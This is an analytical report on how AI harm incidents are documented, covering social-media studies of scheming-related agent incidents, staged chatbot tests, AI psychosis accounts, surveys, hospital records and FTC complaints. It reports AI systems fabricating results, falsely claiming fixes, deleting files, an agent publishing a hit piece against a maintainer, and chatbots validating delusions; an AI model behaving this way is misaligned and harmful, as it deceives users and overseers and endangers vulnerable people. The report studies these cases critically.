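The check cannot show how many of the 698 incidents are mistaken. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour and posts with none, whereas Claude's real task was to find a few hundred cases among 183,420 posts. If Claude wrongly gave a qualifying score to one unsuitable post in 500, about 365 of the 895 reports would be false. A test on 52 posts is far too small to detect an error rate that low.

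Most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse. The exceptions included the loss of years of files and a mistaken transfer of cryptocurrency worth about $270,000. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that in the more severe cases an agent may simply have misunderstood its instructions. The harm is the same either way, but the explanation matters to anyone using the data as evidence of scheming.

The researchers also write that the AIID captured "only a small fraction" of their incidents, without giving a number. Later, between May and July 2026, the AIID added 148 incidents of all kinds, according to Atherton, while the continuing X project logged 464 in June and July alone. The AIID did not necessarily overlook the rest, since some, such as an agent falsely claiming to have fixed a bug, may not meet its harm requirement. The X data are also not fully independent of the press, since they include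 an alleged murder-suicide from a lawsuit that Reuters had reported.

### Did incidents really rise fivefold?

The study's best-known result is a 4.9-fold rise in monthly incidents. To check whether people were simply posting more about AI, the researchers compared it with two other counts:

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
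| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

Incidents per screened post rose about 2.9-fold. This is good evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that the rate of misbehaviour stayed the same and incidents rose only because more people were discussing it. In a regression over the whole period, incidents grew by an estimated 47% a month, or about 27% after the researchers controlled for the volume of both kinds of posts. The increase is too large to be chance, but the tests cannot identify its cause.

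In the relation N ≈ E × h × p × d, the baseline corrects for part of p, the chance that a harm gets into the record, but does not measure E, the amount of use. OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for running AI agents, appeared in November 2025, and several companies released more capable agents during the study. If people gave agents three times as many tasks in the last month as in the first, the whole 2.9-fold rise could have occurred without any increase in misbehaviour per task. The number of posts about AI in general is a poor substitute for the number of agent tasks, because it includes posts about chatbots that only answer questions and cannot, for example, delete a folder. The researchers did not have the task counts, which the companies hold.

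Reporting habits may also have changed. If users learned to attach fuller logs, more of their posts would reach a score of 5. The search terms also favour the later months, because they include OpenClaw and its earlier names, which hardly anyone could have used in October 2025. The baselines use the same list of AI names, which cancels out some of this effect but probably not all of it, since a post about OpenClaw is more likely than the average AI post to concern an agent acting on someone's files.

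Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention greater use of agents and changes in reporting as possible explanations, and say that their method cannot reliably track how inclined models are to scheme.

Later counts do not show a steady rise. The project, now called the Loss of Control Observatory, recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) described the behaviour as happening "at record pace", and the OECD's monitor titled its entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). But July's total works out at 9.9 incidents a day, about the same as the 10.0 a day in March, the last month of the original study. If the method stayed the same, the rate fell by about half between March and June and then recovered.

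### What screenshots and share links prove

Both studies depend on what users chose to show. The Reddit posts are mostly unsupported descriptions, while the X study required a transcript, usually as a screenshot or a share link.

A share link opens a copy of a conversation on the AI company's own website. The link is strong evidence that the chatbot produced the words on the page, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that such transcripts cannot be faked. It is weaker evidence of how the conversation came about. The user may have generated many answers and shared only the worst, or may have set standing instructions that the shared page does not display. Readers also cannot use the page to confirm what happened outside the chat, such as whether a file was deleted or whether the user believed a false answer.

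A screenshot is weaker evidence than a share link, because anyone can alter the text on a web page before capturing it, or crop out an earlier message in which the user asked the chatbot to play a villain. Researchers still need screenshots, because agents that run in a command-line window do not normally produce share links. The evidence for the behaviour with the most serious consequences is therefore often a screenshot. The study does not break down its 698 incidents by type of evidence.

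To reduce the risk of fakes, the researchers told Claude to reject jokes, promotional posts and conversations in which the user had deliberately provoked the behaviour, and to prefer an ordinary error as the explanation when in doubt. These instructions should remove obvious cases, but a careful forgery would probably pass because Claude saw only the post and its images. For some uses of the data, the researchers suggest also contacting the people who posted.

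Some posts that appear to show AI behaviour are written by people. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* notes that Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents, contained a great deal of activity by people pretending to be agents. AI also writes posts on networks meant for people. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that social media contain growing amounts of AI-generated text, but neither study describes checking for posts that AI wrote. This gap matters more on Reddit, where the text is often the only evidence.

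Even a genuine transcript can mislead when it contains a confession. In several of the X incidents, a user accused a chatbot of lying and it agreed, sometimes giving a motive. One coding agent wrote that it had invented results "so you'd stop being angry". Chatbots often go along with an accusation, and a model's account of its reasons may not match the process that produced its earlier answer. The agent's explanation is therefore poor evidence of why it invented the results, though the results themselves are evidence that it did. Shaffer Shane and colleagues urge similar caution about incidents that rest mainly on a model's written reasoning.

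### Who posts on Reddit and X

Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Rowe and colleagues expect their taxonomy to underrepresent harms to older adults, women, people who do not speak English and marginalised communities. They did not systematically test Gemini on languages other than English, so it may also have misread some posts in those languages.

People who post about AI on X tend to be technology professionals and enthusiasts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think their posts overrepresent coding agents and underrepresent consumer chatbots and the use of AI in healthcare, education and government. A programmer working on a personal project can post a log of an agent's mistakes, but a hospital employee who sees a similar failure may be bound by confidentiality. Combining the two datasets would not remove these gaps, because people who post on either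 site tend to be comfortable with technology and willing to discuss it in public.

The same researchers expected to find more incidents on other platforms, including Reddit, and the Reddit data suggest they were right. Rowe and colleagues' subcategory for agents that act without approval or get stuck in loops contains 8,933 posts. This count is not comparable with the 698 incidents on X, because it covers 18 months, includes repeat reports and counts posts whether or not they have a transcript.

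### The matplotlib case

The one incident that scored 8 is unusually easy to check because most of it took place in public. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, proposed a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal. Willison (2026) reported on 12 February, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Anyone could read the proposal, the refusal and the blog post without relying on screenshots.

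Outsiders could not tell whether a person had instructed the agent to attack Shambaugh. At first nobody claimed responsibility, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. In mid-February the agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". The Decoder reported that the operator apologised and claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it before publication.

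The operator also released the agent's standing instructions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found nothing in them explicitly designed to trigger such behaviour, and concluded that the agent had acted outside its operator's intentions. That is plausible, but the instructions came from an anonymous person with an obvious reason to deny ordering the attack. Without the agent's full logs, outsiders cannot tell whether the operator sent it other messages.

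The AIID lists the case as Incident 1373, with six reports and the word "allegedly" in the title. One report, AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), is Shambaugh's own post about the operator's statement. At least one press article was less reliable than these first-hand documents. 404 Media reported that the technology site Ars Technica withdrew its article on the case because it contained quotations that an AI tool had made up.

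## Video essays, support groups and consumer complaints

Most forum posts about AI harm are short. People with more to tell sometimes make a video, fill in a support group's form or complain to a regulator. These longer accounts give far more detail about a person's life before and after the harm, but they often include little of the chatbot conversation, so they are harder to check than a shared transcript.

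The videos differ in what they can prove. In a staged self-experiment, the creator pretends to be vulnerable and records the chatbot's replies. In personal testimony, people describe what happened to them. In commentary, the creator discusses cases that others have reported.

### Staged experiments

In late 2025 the American YouTuber Eddy Burback released *ChatGPT made me delusional*, an hour-long film that he originally intended as a comedy, according to Boing Boing. He told ChatGPT that he had been the smartest baby in the world in 1996. It took the chatbot two messages to agree, according to Miller (2025) in *ChatGPT Plays Along With YouTuber’s Delusions, Things Turn Dark Fast*. ChatGPT later encouraged him to leave his family, move to a recreational vehicle in a remote area and use radio towers to amplify his brainwaves.

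If the replies are genuine, they show that ChatGPT could respond this way. One example is enough to refute a claim that a company's safeguards always work. It says almost nothing about how often they fail. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 2% of messages, and treat the messages as independent. The chance of at least one dangerous answer in a conversation of 200 messages is then

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

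A creator who keeps only the worst few minutes could make much the same film about this chatbot as about one that fails 20% of the time. Viewers would need the full logs to count the harmless replies and see whether the creator had discarded other conversations. Walker (2025), a blogger who linked to Burback's film, admired the editing, but good editing removes the dull replies that a researcher would need.

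Burback was also acting. A chatbot might treat an absurd claim about a genius baby as a game, and someone with a real delusion might write differently. Shaffer Shane and colleagues excluded deliberately provoked behaviour from their X study, so they would probably have rejected his conversations.

The video journalist Caelan Conrad ran a similar test, which Wilkins describes in *AI Therapist Goes Haywire, Urges User to Go on Killing Spree*. Conrad posed as a suicidal user and spent an hour each with a Replika companion and a Character.AI bot that claimed to be a licensed therapist. The Character.AI bot could not give a reason against suicide and went along with a plan to kill members of a licensing board.

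Wilkins compares this with a Stanford study in which researchers gave test prompts to several therapy chatbots. The answers agreed with human therapists' training about 50% of the time, and one bot, Noni, responded appropriately to about 40% of its prompts. Unlike Conrad's film, the study gives rates, but only per test prompt. Nobody outside the companies knows how often real users send messages like these.

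Databases accept some staged tests. The AI Incident Database includes STAT's *I spent two hours telling a chatbot about mental health problems* (2025), a written essay that first appeared on a consumer group's website. In the OECD's monitor, *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025) covers a test that King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK ran with simulated patients. Both reached the databases as text from a news outlet. Burback's film seems to have no entry in the AI Incident Database, though it probably reached a far larger audience.

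### Personal testimony on TikTok

Anthony Duncan, 32, calls himself a survivor of "AI psychosis", an informal term, not a recognised diagnosis, for delusions or paranoia that develop or worsen during heavy chatbot use. In a TikTok video posted on 2 November 2025, he says he cut himself off from friends and family, lost his job and came to believe he was a federal agent and a shape-shifting being, and that ChatGPT affirmed these beliefs. The video had more than 1.3 million views when The Daily Dot published *I accused all my family of being Satanic* (2025) three days later.

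In *Man Describes How ChatGPT Led Him Straight Into Psychosis*, Landymore adds details from Duncan's Newsweek interview. Duncan said ChatGPT had recommended pseudoephedrine, a decongestant with stimulant effects, for his allergies, although he had told it about his past drug addiction. He was then addicted to pseudoephedrine for five months. His mother eventually called the police, and he spent four days in a psychiatric ward.

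Duncan showed Newsweek an excerpt in which ChatGPT reassured him about taking the drug. The excerpt supports that part of his account, but not his main claim that the chatbot affirmed his delusions. Stimulant misuse can cause psychosis by itself. If his account is accurate, ChatGPT may have contributed by giving bad medical advice as well as by agreeing with him, and even with a complete log, we could not tell how much each contributed.

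Duncan told Newsweek that he recognised the chatbot's role about a week after leaving the ward. His account is therefore a reconstruction of a period when, as he says himself, he could not tell what was real. It may still be true, but a relative's recollections or medical notes would be valuable evidence. The press coverage added little of this kind, because all three articles depend on Duncan's own account. The Daily Dot worked from the video and got no immediate reply from him, Newsweek interviewed him, and Landymore drew on both the video and the interview.

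Viewers sometimes cannot tell whether a video is testimony. When the technology investor Geoff Lewis posted a video about ChatGPT, some viewers were unsure whether he was performing or in crisis, according to The Daily Dot.

Companies rarely respond publicly to individual videos. The closest example of a response concerns Kendra Hilty, whose TikTok series of August 2025 described her feelings for her psychiatrist and her conversations with chatbots about those feelings. The Daily Dot's *TikTok’s wildest story right now* quotes her as saying that a "staggering" number of people had contacted her about similar experiences. NBC News' *What happens when chatbots shape your reality?* discussed the series alongside a statement from Anthropic, which said it knew of "rare instances" in which its chatbot Claude departed from its intended behaviour with users who had mental health problems. The statement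 did not address Hilty's case. Confidentiality would have made it hard for her psychiatrist to give another account.

### What audiences reward

There seems to be no research on how accurate or typical videos about AI harm are. *A bridge, not a destination* is a study of YouTube viewers' opinions of AI mental health support and human therapy, which is a different subject. Studies of other mental health videos give some idea of what to expect.

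*Telepsychology and digital mental health communication* analysed 50 widely viewed TikTok videos about online therapy. Personal stories attracted the most comments, shares and emotional reactions, while videos that referred to professional standards attracted less interaction on average. *Insufficient Quality of Mental Health Information on German-Speaking TikTok* rated 177 videos about mental disorders and found more than half incorrect or overgeneralised. Laypeople were more likely than professionals to make incorrect videos. These ratings mostly concern general claims about disorders, so they do not show that people misreport their own experiences.

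*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), an audit that used automated accounts, found that TikTok's recommendations depend mainly on how long people watch. So a creator who describes a dramatic breakdown will probably reach more people than one who describes three bad weeks. This selection happens after the harm and the decision to film it, and it affects which cases journalists notice.

Commentary increases the attention further without adding cases. In March 2026, for example, Sky News ran an item called *The AI delusion problem is bigger than we thought*, about a study of Claude conversations by Anthropic and the University of Toronto. David Stephen quotes the item in an article. The number of videos and articles discussing the study shows only public interest and adds nothing to the study's evidence about chatbots.

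### The Human Line Project

*Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin) reports that Etienne Brisson, a young Quebecer, founded the Human Line Project in 2025 while a relative was in hospital after a breakdown. The project supports people who believe a chatbot damaged their mental health, or a relative's, and campaigns on the issue. Brisson found early members by messaging people on Reddit and collected their stories through an online form, according to Michigan Public (2026). The group also puts members in touch with journalists and researchers.

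The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports that the support group has about 400 members, about 20 of whom attend each weekly meeting. The group screens applicants because defenders of AI disrupted early meetings. Screening protects members, but it also means the group hears mainly from people who already blame a chatbot.

The same person can appear in several channels. Allan Brooks of Toronto spent 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT about what he believed was a mathematical breakthrough. The OECD's AIM lists his case as *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025). Two months later, the Human Line Project hired him as its first employee. An analyst who combined the group's cases with those in a database would count him twice.

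Brooks also kept his conversation, which makes his case much easier to examine than Duncan's. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports on Steven Adler's analysis of it. Adler had the whole log, so he could study how the exchange developed and how often the chatbot behaved in a certain way. A film or an interview includes only the parts that someone selected or remembered.

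### The study of 185 accounts

The most detailed study so far of people who report such harm, *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), analysed responses to the group's form from 7 August 2025 to 2 February 2026. The group removed names and other identifying details before sending the responses to King's College London. This protected the people concerned, but it also means outsiders cannot tell how many of the cases are already in a database or a lawsuit.

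The form drew 137 first-hand responses, from people describing harm to themselves, and 100 second-hand responses, from relatives, partners, friends and others. The researchers discarded duplicates, empty responses and those with too little detail, which cut the first-hand responses by 31%, to 95, and the second-hand ones by only 10%, to 90. If illness made it hard for some people to write a usable account, this step removed some of the most relevant cases.

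A pair of raters with clinical experience coded each feature in each account as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third rater settled disagreements, and the published figures count only features coded as present. Delusions were present in 102 of the 185 accounts (55.1%). Of those 102 accounts, 50 (49.0%) also described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Many of the other 52 did not mention the chatbot's response, so a lack of reported validation does not mean the chatbot disagreed. Only three of the 185 accounts described a chatbot challenging someone's beliefs.

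The most common theme among people with delusions was a belief that the AI was conscious, which appeared in 47 of the 102 accounts. Across the full set, 39 people had been admitted to hospital and 31 had lost a job. Four second-hand accounts described a death by suicide.

The raters often disagreed about whether a delusion was present. Morrin and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

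κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For delusions, the raters agreed on 70.8% of the 185 accounts, and a third rater decided the other 54. Kappa was 0.52, which implies a chance agreement of about 39%. Some of the disagreements were presumably between "present" and "possibly mentioned", but the headline figure of 55.1% depends on many uncertain judgments. A short account written months later may not show how firmly someone held a belief, and the raters could not interview anyone.

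Kappa can be low even when raters nearly always agree. For harm to others, agreement was 93.5% but kappa was only 0.27, because the feature was so rare that raters would have agreed about 91% of the time by chance. The kappa of 0.35 for a first presentation of mental illness is more worrying, because the raters disagreed on 48 accounts and whether chatbots can make previously healthy people ill is one of the main questions in the debate.

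Morrin and colleagues describe their results as preliminary signal detection. In drug safety, a signal is a pattern of reports that justifies investigation but does not establish cause or frequency. *ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis and Mental Health Crisis* (2026), an AI-written summary of several other cases on the OECD's monitor, goes further and states that the chatbot's interactions "directly triggered these harms". The AI Incident Database covers a similar group of cases in *Incident 1106*, whose title includes the word "allegedly".

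Brisson co-authored the study and runs the organisation that collected the data, although the King's College researchers did the coding independently. Two other authors have received OpenAI funding for unrelated research. The original responses are not public, so others cannot repeat the coding from scratch.

The group's own totals are higher than the study's four deaths and 39 hospital admissions. By March 2026 it had collected stories from 22 countries, including 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations, according to a Guardian article that Stephen quotes. The group may have included later cases and cases that reached it outside the form, but nobody can reconcile the two sets of figures without a published list.

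### Why users and relatives report different harms

| Feature | First-hand accounts | Second-hand accounts | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | +53.9 |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% | +37.9 |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% | +28.9 |
| First presentation of mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% | +27.3 |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% | +2.2 |
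| Chatbot validated beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% | −12.3 |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% | −20.0 |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% | −45.8 |

People who have died cannot report their own harm, and people who have lost insight, meaning that they do not recognise their beliefs as symptoms, have no reason to. Morrin and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why loss of insight and most delusional themes are more common in second-hand accounts. Relatives may also be more likely to write about severe or conspicuous cases.

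Deaths explain almost none of the gap in isolation between the two groups. Even if all four people who died had been isolated, removing them would lower the second-hand figure only from 84.4% to 83.7%. The two groups also had almost the same rates of hospital admission, including involuntary admission, so the hospital figures don't suggest a large difference in severity. Loss of insight may matter more, since it affected most of the people relatives described.

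The form itself is another likely cause. It included a direct question for relatives about whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships, and later listed "Isolation" in a checklist of harms. If the form for users did not prompt them in the same way, fewer would have mentioned it. Such an effect can be large, as the last row of the table shows. Relatives were much less likely to mention an earlier diagnosis, and the survey had no question for them about one. Because of that omission, the study's figure of 32.4% with previous mental illness is also too low to use as an estimate for the whole group.

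Relatives and users also see different things. A partner notices when someone stops coming to dinner, while the user may feel less alone because the chatbot is always available. Companionship was a reason for use in 31.6% of first-hand accounts but only 7.8% of second-hand ones. Users have read the conversations, which probably explains why almost all the accounts of a chatbot encouraging harm came from them. Leaving out either group would therefore change what kind of harm the accounts appear to show, as well as how severe it seems.

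A second-hand account requires someone close enough to notice a change, so people who lived alone and had no close relatives could appear in the data only through their own reports. The people described in second-hand accounts were older than those who reported for themselves, with a median age of 38 compared with 30, and more of them were recorded as married. This may explain some of the difference in relationship breakdown between the two groups.

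### A comparison with hospital records

Medical records avoid some of these problems, because patients do not have to seek out a group that collects stories of AI harm. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) used records from December 2022 to April 2026 for 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They searched the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder for AI-related words, then read the matches. According to the notes, chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 patients, or 0.013% of the 215,712.

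Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, but 25 had taken psychiatric medication before and 16 had previously been hospitalised for psychiatric care. The researchers judged that a chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases and had worsened existing symptoms in 18. These findings suggest caution about the 45% of Human Line accounts that describe a suspected new illness.

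The Vanderbilt figure probably understates how often this happens among such patients, because a case could be found only if someone mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. Bergson and colleagues therefore recommend routinely asking patients about AI use. The 0.013% figure is also not a rate for chatbot users, since most patients in the denominator did not have psychosis and many may never have used a chatbot.

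### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Americans can also complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Its complaint database, Consumer Sentinel, mainly serves law enforcement, and journalists had to file public records requests to see the complaints about chatbots.

Gizmodo's *'This Was Trauma by Simulation'* describes what a 2025 request turned up: 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the FTC had received in about a year. Many were about ordinary consumer problems, such as cancelling a subscription or falling for a fake ChatGPT site. Others described physical harm, including to a puppy that got sick after its owner followed ChatGPT's feeding advice. Gizmodo printed eight of the complaints, most of them about psychological distress, so its readers would get a distorted idea of the full set.

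One complaint to the FTC came from a mother in Utah, who said that ChatGPT had told her son not to take his medication and that his parents were dangerous. The FTC had removed personal details before releasing the complaints, and Gizmodo could not verify them. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* later reported about 200 complaints against major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and did not verify them either. Some of these were about cryptocurrency services that people had confused with xAI. Gizmodo's and FedScoop's totals probably include some of the same complaints, so adding them would count those complaints twice.

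Several of Gizmodo's eight complainants offered the chatbot's admissions as proof. A user in Pennsylvania wrote that ChatGPT had falsely claimed to be contacting human support every hour, and had later said that its programming put the brand before customers. The false claims are a plausible harm that a log could confirm. The later explanation, like the chatbot confessions in the X study, is poor evidence of how the system works. Incident databases also contain such admissions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1151* concerns a man who went to hospital after ChatGPT reportedly encouraged his theory of faster-than-light travel, and the entry includes an acknowledgement of fault that ChatGPT produced when his mother prompted it.

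A complaint from Washington state described a 57-minute conversation of 71 exchanges and called itself "admissible testimony from within the system itself". The wording suggests a chatbot may have helped write it. If so, the system that the complaint is about wrote part of it, and the clinical and legal language does not show that a clinician or lawyer had assessed the case.

The small number of complaints does not show that harm is rare. Few people upset by a chatbot would think to write to a trade regulator, and the FTC does not respond to each complaint. An agency spokesperson told FedScoop that the FTC uses complaints to direct its investigations, but did not say whether it was using these complaints to investigate any AI service.

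Advocacy groups can submit a much fuller case. Almost two dozen of them, led by the Consumer Federation of America, asked the FTC to investigate bots on Meta and Character.AI that claimed to be licensed therapists, according to 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say*. Unlike a redacted account of a private breakdown, this allegation is one outsiders can test, by asking a bot about its qualifications.

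In September 2025 the FTC began an inquiry into AI companion products. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) opens with the death of Adam Raine and the chat logs he left. His parents' lawsuit had made the case public two weeks earlier. Individual complaints may also have influenced the decision to open the inquiry, but the FTC has not said so.

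## Which harms and which people are missing

People who complain to a regulator or join a support group know they have been harmed and are willing to say so. Many others are missing from the evidence. Sometimes nobody noticed the harm, or the people who noticed had a reason to keep quiet. In other cases, someone reported it in a place or language that database compilers do not read. These causes need different remedies. Better translation helps only with harms that someone has already reported, and a promise of anonymity helps only people who know they have been harmed.

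### Workers

In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) tested how easily a policymaker could find harms to workers in the two main databases. The OECD's AIM labels each entry with the groups it affects, including "workers". On 1 August 2024, a search for that label in the United States since January 2023 returned 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) offered no such filter. Ledford downloaded all 721 of its incidents and searched their 3,545 reports for seven terms, including "hiring", "firing" and "worker death". Ledford then checked the matches and classed 57 incidents as related to labour. No single term would have been enough. "Scheduling" matched six incidents, all relevant, but missed the other 51. "Compensation" matched 33, of which only 11 were relevant.

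The totals of 600 and 57 count different things. AIM had marked 35% of its worker incidents as future threats, compared with 25% of all its entries. Its worker label covers people who build AI systems, such as engineers under pressure, as well as people whose jobs the systems change. Ledford's count of 57 excludes speculation, and it also excludes errors in unemployment benefits because they fell outside the workplace. The AIM search predates November 2024, when AIM changed its method, so the same query might now give a different number.

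AIM's worker incidents were concentrated in arts and entertainment, and many of those involved copyright or the use of a performer's likeness. The Hollywood strikes received heavy coverage, which Ledford notes had little to do with industries' relative exposure to AI. Reporters' framing also affects which incidents a search can find. Some articles about Amazon's recruiting tool, which ranked female applicants lower, focused mainly on flawed data. An incident may therefore involve work even if few articles about it mention that.

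### Children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 public incidents involving people under 18, with 1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. It assigns each incident one main cause and, where the reports allowed, one type of harm to the individual child.

Sexualisation and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79. The list of possible harms also included desensitisation and loss of creativity, but no incident received either label. Jiao and colleagues warn that these figures show which harms become public, not which are most common. Fake nude images of a pupil can lead to a police investigation and a news story, while dependence on a chatbot usually develops in private.

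The rule of one harm per child also hides some slower harms. The researchers coded Sewell Setzer's case as loss of life, so his months of attachment to a chatbot appear only under the cause. Their cause labels are less reliable than their harm labels, with agreement between coders of 0.67 for causes and 0.73 for harms, where 1 is perfect.

The data include no child's own account, since every incident came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. Journalists sometimes quote teenagers. Richards and colleagues describe a 14-year-old student in the case of the fake nude images at a New Jersey high school who spoke publicly, started a charity and lobbied in Washington with her mother. But reporters chose which of her words to print. A younger child, or one whose parents don't know what happened, is unlikely to reach a reporter.

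### Victims who never used the system

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC in which generative AI was at fault. Two researchers recorded up to two harmed groups for each incident. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes or magazine editors flooded with AI-written submissions. Malicious use was the most common cause, contributing to 198 incidents.

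By contrast, an earlier study of 639 incidents, *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues, 2024), found that in the vast majority of cases the victim was the person interacting with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, since the earlier study covered all kinds of AI. For example, someone who makes a deepfake gets what they want from the software while harming another person.

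This is probably only part of the explanation. Richards and colleagues also covered all kinds of AI, and they found harm to users in just 35% of the AIID's incidents and to the public in 39%. Definitions may account for much of the disagreement. Richards and colleagues put job applicants screened by software in a separate group, "participants", but another researcher could reasonably say that they interact with the system. Richards and colleagues' earlier study also used language models to classify incidents, while Li and colleagues read theirs.

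Li and colleagues' coding rules may also have made their result more likely. When an incident involved more than two types of harm, they kept only the two most severe, and they judged severity partly by the size of the group affected. Harm to a community or to society was therefore more likely to be kept than harm to one user.

Harm to users can be harder to see than harm to other people. Li and colleagues acknowledge that isolation, addiction and the loss of critical thinking may fall largely on users and rarely lead to a public incident. On Reddit, where people can report harm themselves, most posts about AI harm describe harm to the writer. The finding that most victims are not users is therefore well supported for publicised incidents involving generative AI, but it may not hold for all the harm generative AI causes.

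### Harm without an event

The literary scholar Rob Nixon uses the term "slow violence" for harm that "occurs gradually and out of sight". In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (Nixon, 2013), an excerpt from his 2011 book, he argues that people usually think of violence as a sudden event that happens to particular bodies at a particular time, which makes it newsworthy. Pollution and radiation do not fit this pattern. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, and women there were still giving birth to severely deformed babies in the 1980s.

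Teo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and its 'slow violence' to human rights*, applies the idea to AI, arguing that people are increasingly unable to understand the harms AI systems do to them or to hold anyone accountable, and that this gradually weakens the protection human rights are supposed to provide. Teo makes a philosophical argument and doesn't measure the damage, but a list of incidents is badly suited to recording damage of this kind.

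The databases exclude much slow harm by definition. The AIID's editors first ask whether there was a specific event, and AIAAIC defines an incident as a "sudden" event that becomes public. Suppose a student lets a chatbot write every essay for three years and never learns to write well. No single essay did the damage, so an editor would have no event or date to record.

Slow harm from AI may be even harder to document than pollution. A chemist can test soil years after a spill, but measuring how much AI has harmed a student's writing requires knowing how well the student would have written without it.

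### How biased decisions come to light

In credit and benefit decisions, a harm that no individual can prove may still become visible when groups are compared. Suppose a lender's model refuses 20% of applicants from one group and 24% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. With 10,000 applicants in each group, the second group has 2,400 refusals, 400 more than it would have at the first group's rate. Someone refused in the second group therefore has only a one-in-six chance of being among those 400, and would lose in a civil court, where a claim must be more likely than not to be true.

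A comparison of the two groups can detect what an individual cannot, if it includes enough people. If both groups really had the same refusal rate of about 22%, the typical chance difference between them (the standard error) would be

√(2 × 0.22 × 0.78 / n)

where n is the number of applicants in each group. For n = 100 this is about 5.9 percentage points, so a gap of four points or more would appear by chance about half the time. For n = 10,000 it is about 0.6 points, and a four-point gap would almost never be chance. An advice charity that saw 100 clients from each group could not detect the bias, but a regulator with the lender's full records could.

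Like ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS scores, this method requires data on everyone. The data must include each applicant's group and enough financial information to compare similar applicants. The auditor must also think of the right comparison, because a model that penalises certain postcodes may look fair if the auditor compares only men and women.

Families in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal noticed the harm long before the public learned about the software. In August 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, published a report criticising the tax authority's harsh treatment of 232 families whose benefits it had stopped. The Dutch Data Protection Authority did not announce until July 2020 that the tax authority's risk-scoring model had unlawfully used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. The families knew that their payments had stopped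 but could not see how the model scored them or other applicants.

Academic researchers can do the same work in medicine. The AIID lists as Incident 123 a sepsis algorithm that made far more errors than its developer had advertised, and Richards and colleagues link the response to independent public-sector research. A patient whom the algorithm missed could not have known that an alert should have sounded, but researchers could find the problem by comparing the algorithm's predictions with many patients' diagnoses.

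### Reasons to stay silent

Many harms are obvious to someone who doesn't report them. Abercrombie and colleagues point out that without a reporting law, companies have little incentive to admit failures that could damage their reputation or expose them to lawsuits. They add that the public often fails to report harm too, because people know little about the dangers of AI.

Companies' silence may matter most in essential services. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), which focuses on India, describes organisations as hesitant to report and says that voluntary databases miss incidents in critical infrastructure. Agarwal and Nene found that media, entertainment, sport and the arts made up 21.3% of AIAAIC's incidents in May 2024, compared with 4.4% for banking and financial services. Telecommunications and electricity were not among the seven largest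 sectors. Agarwal and Nene accept that incidents may be less frequent there, but a database of public reports cannot show whether a sector has few failures or conceals them. Governments also keep some cases secret. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of terrorism-related incidents that authorities suppress for national security.

Victims of sexual images often don't report them because of shame or fear of their families. Many young women in India avoid reporting online abuse because they expect relatives to blame them or restrict their freedom, according to eShe's *Girija Oak's AI-morphed photos* (2025). One survivor recalled a police officer's advice to block the abusers and, if that failed, "delete your account and leave". The women's rights organisation Equality Now (2025) also describes police advising survivors to leave social media. A woman who follows this advice may lose the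 messages she needs to prove what happened.

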